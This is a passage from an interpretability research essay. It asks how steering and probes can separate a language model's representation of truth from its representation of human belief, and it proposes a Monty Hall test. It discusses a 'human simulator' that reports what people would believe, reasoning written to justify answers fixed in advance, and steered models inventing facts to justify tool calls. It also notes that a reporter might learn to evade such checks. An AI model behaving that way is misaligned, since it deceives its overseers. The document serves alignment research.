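As before, flipping h changes the stated answer by 8 and flipping t changes it by only 1. For the plan, flipping h has no effect, while flipping t changes the forecast by 6. Someone who looked only at the stated answer would therefore choose h as the truth feature, but someone who looked at the plan would choose t.

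Comparing the pattern of effects across outputs is better than averaging them, because adding more outputs to the average would not by itself fix the problem. With nine outputs like the stated answer and one forecast of a plan, flipping h would still have an average effect of 7.2, compared with 1.5 for flipping t.

The forecast of the plan can separate human belief (h) from truth (t) even on statements that people can check. On these statements, h and t are always equal in ordinary runs, but flipping h in a late layer makes them differ, and the forecast doesn't change. However, researchers first need a direction for each variable, and the difference in means on checkable statements mixes the two, so adding it changes all three outputs. An effect on the forecast of the plan therefore shows that a direction contains truth, but the direction could also contain human belief. To detect that, researchers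 also have to measure the forecast of people's reactions on statements that fool people.

### Reporting a value and reasoning from it

In real models, the information behind a report and the information behind an inference can also come apart. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave small models an object's color and a rule for who should receive it: blue and green objects go to Anna, red and brown ones to Ben. The model could then either report the color or name the recipient. Using distributed alignment search, they trained one subspace to change the reported color and another to change the recipient. They then tested the effect of each subspace on both outputs:

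| Model | Subspace trained to change | Color changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Color | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Color | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Recipient | 29% | 100% |

In Qwen, the subspace that completely controlled the reported color had no effect on the inference. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where changing the color also changed the recipient about half the time. The test was uninformative for a third model, Pythia-2.8B, because it couldn't apply the rule. The two subspaces were close to perpendicular in Qwen and Falcon3, with average cosines of 0.11 and 0.17. The effects of 32 and 29 percent on the reported color may be little more than disturbance, since random eight-dimensional subspaces flipped 28 to 38 percent of answers in another experiment.

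Steele and colleagues conclude that the value a model reports and the value it reasons with lie in different subspaces. Another possibility is that the model had already applied the rule before the intervention, so one subspace held the color ("blue") and the other held the recipient ("Anna"). Changing the color would then leave the recipient unchanged. The choice of layers makes this plausible. The subspace experiments in Qwen used layer 34 of 36, which left only two layers to apply the rule to a new color. Those in Falcon3 used layer 13 of 22, and there the color did affect the recipient. The two models differ in other ways, so a sweep over layers within one model would be a better test.

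The training may also have contributed to the separation. It optimized each subspace to change one output, so it did not favor a subspace that both outputs depend on, if there was one. Training a subspace to change the color and the recipient together would show whether a shared one exists. This would be a sensible objective for a truth feature, because a belief should support both the report and the inference.

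The experiment still shows that the subspace with the largest effect on the report can be one that the inference does not use, as happened in Qwen. Prompt wording also matters. Earlier versions of the test failed when the prompt repeated the color near the question, because the model could copy the color from the text instead of using the altered activation.

The rest of the study suggests that truth and belief may not be as separate as the toy model assumes. Steele and colleagues used prompts that give an object one color in reality and another in some other context, such as a painting, a hypothetical situation or a person's belief. They trained a subspace to control which color the model gives in one context, then applied it unchanged to the others. In Qwen, this flipped 81 to 85 percent of the answers. A model may therefore store facts and beliefs in the same form and use a shared mechanism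 to select between them. The prompts stated every color and belief outright, so it is unclear whether the model would treat beliefs it had to infer the same way.

### Confidence and the length of reasoning

Confidence is a more encouraging example, because a direction found through one output also controlled another. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Such models often keep checking an answer after they reach it. The models proposed an answer about eight times on average, but about 87 percent of the responses contained only one distinct answer.

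At each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The difference in means between high and low ratings gave them a confidence direction. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction in the same way from the last proposal in each response and the earlier ones. They steered both ways along each direction and measured the total range of the effect on the rating and on the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But", which signals backtracking:

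| Model | Direction | Range of confidence rating | Range of backtracking probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 4.717 | 0.585 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 1.080 | 0.556 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 4.286 | 0.645 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 1.222 | 0.641 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Confidence | 6.089 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Commitment | 0.563 | 0.814 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, although the researchers had not used backtracking to find the confidence direction. The commitment direction had much less effect on the ratings. This asymmetry would be expected if several processes in the model use confidence and the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of the next word. The most effective commitment directions did seem to be linked to particular words, such as "However" and "But".

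The effects lasted when the researchers kept steering as the model wrote. Steering toward more confidence from a proposal partway through the reasoning reduced the number of further proposals by 4.18 on average and shortened the text by 1,323 tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Steering toward less confidence added 4.75 proposals and 2,511 tokens. Steering toward confidence from the beginning reduced accuracy somewhat more on hard problems. Olmo's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent, but waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens before steering avoided most of this loss.

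Cheng and colleagues caution that a successful intervention doesn't guarantee that models naturally use the direction to this extent. In ordinary runs, the value along it correlated with committing to an answer in Olmo and Qwen (0.49 and 0.64) but not at all in the DeepSeek model. In some responses, the model settled for an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem. A model's confidence could also be an expectation that a grader will accept its answer, which would also give it reason to stop checking. The study shows that several downstream processes can use a single direction, but the ones it measured could depend on either truth or expected approval.

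### Reasoning fitted to a steered answer

If intervening on a truth direction changes both a model's conclusion and the reasoning before it, this suggests that the intervention altered a belief. It may have changed only the answer, though, since a model can write reasoning to support an answer it has already selected.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. The researchers trained probes on the activation just before the model began to reason, on tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The probes predicted the model's final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance, in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. They scored lower on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), a task on which the larger models also gained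 a lot from writing out their reasoning. When the researchers replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations.

They then steered the model along the probe's direction while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and was more effective than steering along perpendicular directions of the same length. In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When steered, it said that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the premises were all true, but the conclusion did not follow from them.

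The claim about basketball could be the effect of a changed belief, because someone who found the sentence plausible might well infer that Messi plays basketball. It could equally be a justification that the model produced for an answer fixed in advance. Because both explanations predict the same text, it would be more informative to ask the steered model a separate question, such as which sport Messi plays, where the false premise would not help justify the earlier answer.

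Conclusions that don't follow from the stated premises suggest that the direction can bypass the written reasoning. But Cox and colleagues steered at every token, including those of the final answer, so the direction may have acted partly on the choice of answer. They suggest stopping the intervention before the answer begins. The written reasoning also has some influence on the answer. On questions about anachronisms, replacing it with misleading reasoning reversed more than half of each model's answers. Steering seldom changed the answers of the one model they tested that had been trained specifically to reason.

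The same problem affects actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two reasoning models would call a tool (an external program such as a weather service). Probes could predict this decision with a score above 0.9 before the model wrote any reasoning. Steering at the highest strength reversed between 11 and 79 percent of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering was meant to cause or prevent a call.

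When a user asked one of the models to play the song "Baby Shark", the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, but the steered model reasoned its way into setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the responses had changed and agreed on 161 cases in which steering had caused a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model had invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in 48 it had noted a real obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

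Longer reasoning is not good evidence of a changed belief either. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B against calling tools on one benchmark, the responses in which it still called a tool became 2.3 times as long. A model can therefore write more while reaching the same decision. The confidence experiments are more convincing because steering one way shortened the reasoning and steering the other way lengthened it, which a general disturbance would not explain.

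### Which outputs depend on the world

An output helps to distinguish truth from human belief if its success depends on the facts even when people are wrong about them. What matters is how training scored the output, more than what kind of output it is:

| Output | What decides its score | Feature with the larger expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation or advice | Ratings from people | Human belief |
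| Tool call or plan | Ratings from people who read it | Human belief |
| Tool call or plan | The result of carrying it out | Truth |
| Forecast of an event | What happens | Truth |
| Forecast of what people will say | What they say | Human belief |

Whether a tool call is a good test therefore depends on what the model's training rewarded. If people rated the model's tool calls by how reasonable they looked, training would favor calls that people approve of. A call to a program that either works or crashes is a better test if training rewarded working programs.

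The choice also has to depend on the particular statement that researchers alter. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction for true and false answers from an unrelated dataset, and it reversed none of the tool decisions. This confirms that their tool-call direction was specific, but it is little evidence of whether the other direction represents truth, because the decision to call a weather service doesn't depend on whether an unrelated statement is true.

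A model can legitimately use a human-belief feature to predict what people will say, so an effect on those predictions does not indicate a problem. If intervening on a candidate feature changes those predictions but not predictions of physical events, the feature probably represents human belief. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggested that researchers might rule out a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond" by looking at how it relates to other neurons.

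They also described how comparing several answers could expose a human simulator without any intervention. Suppose that certain commands to the vault have a 49 percent chance of corrupting the camera and a 1 percent chance of actually stopping the thief, but people mistakenly think each chance is 1 percent. The diamond will look safe about half the time, and people will then consider the two explanations equally likely. Overall, the human simulator gives a 25 percent chance of tampering and a 25 percent chance that the diamond is safe, but only a 0.5 percent chance of both. If the two were independent, as the direct translator correctly reports, those 25 percent chances would imply about a 6 percent chance of both. The discrepancy could reveal that the answers come from a human's reasoning, although a reporter trained to pass this check might learn to correct the correlation.

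Some facts may have no suitable output for the test to measure. If a theft doesn't affect anything the model has to predict or achieve, training does not push the model to connect the theft to a forecast or a choice. The test works best for facts that eventually make a practical difference.

### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal, and its outcomes are predictions. The prompt describes the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors to show that it is empty and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The prompt ends with the statement "Switching and staying are equally likely to win." This is false, since switching wins two times in three, but many people believe it.

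A small change to the rules makes the same statement true. If the host opens one of the other two doors at random and it happens to be empty, switching and staying each win half the time. Most people would accept the statement in both versions, so its truth changes while popular belief stays the same. To change belief but not truth, researchers can keep the original host and describe an audience that has just watched a thousand simulated games. That audience would reject the statement. Researchers could then fit one direction to pairs of prompts that differ in truth and another to pairs that differ in belief. They would need many unrelated puzzles, because in this one the truth direction might instead represent whether the host knows where the prize is.

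They would then steer the model at the end of the statement and measure four outputs, each in a separate run:

- Verdict: is the statement true? The model answers with code letters whose meanings change from trial to trial.
- Forecast: in 300 simulated games, how many will a player who always switches win? The right number is about 200, but it would be about 150 if the statement were true.
- Choice: the prize is worth $90 and switching costs $10. The model calls a program that either switches or stays, and its aim is to win as much as possible.
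- Reaction: how many people in the audience will accept the statement?

Because of the fee, each belief has one best choice. With the original host, switching is worth $50 on average and staying is worth $30. If the statement were true, switching would be worth $35 on average and staying $45.

These are the predictions for the original host and an audience that hasn't seen the simulations:

| What the direction represents | Intervention | Verdict | Forecast | Choice | Reaction |
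|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Toward "true" | May move toward TRUE | Falls toward 150 | Moves toward staying | Little change |
| Human belief | Toward "rejected" | May move toward FALSE | No change | No change | Fewer people accept |
| The answer letter | Either way | Changes, but reverses when the letters do | No change | No change | No change |
| A mixture of truth and belief | Either way | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

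The verdict doesn't distinguish truth from belief, so the test has to use the forecast, the choice and the reaction together to do so. If the intervention changes the choice but not the forecast, the direction might only make one of the two program calls more likely.

Several precautions would reduce the problem of fitted reasoning. The model should give each output without writing any reasoning first, and researchers should stop steering before the output begins. They should also collect verdicts and forecasts in separate runs, so that the model can't make a forecast agree with a verdict it has already given. The usual controls, random directions and matched doses, are also needed here.

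As a positive control, researchers would copy the whole activation at the end of the statement from the version with the random host. The statement has the same wording in both versions, so any effect must come from how the model processed the rules. If this swap didn't change the forecast, the model would probably be working out the number directly from the rules or remembering the famous solution, and the scenario would be unsuitable for testing any candidate. Less familiar puzzles would reduce this risk. If the swap did change the forecast, researchers could compare each candidate's effect on each output with the swap's effect. A direction that reproduced 60 percent of the swap's effect on the forecast and the choice, while barely changing the expected reaction, would be a strong candidate for truth.

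This version can separate truth from popular belief but not from informed belief, since an informed person knows the solution. A harder version could use programs with faults that careful reviewers missed and later test runs exposed. The model would predict a program's output, choose whether to run it or a slower alternative, and predict the reviewers' verdict. Intervening on a direction that represents what informed reviewers would believe should change only the predicted verdict, while intervening on a truth direction should change the predicted output and the choice but not the predicted verdict.
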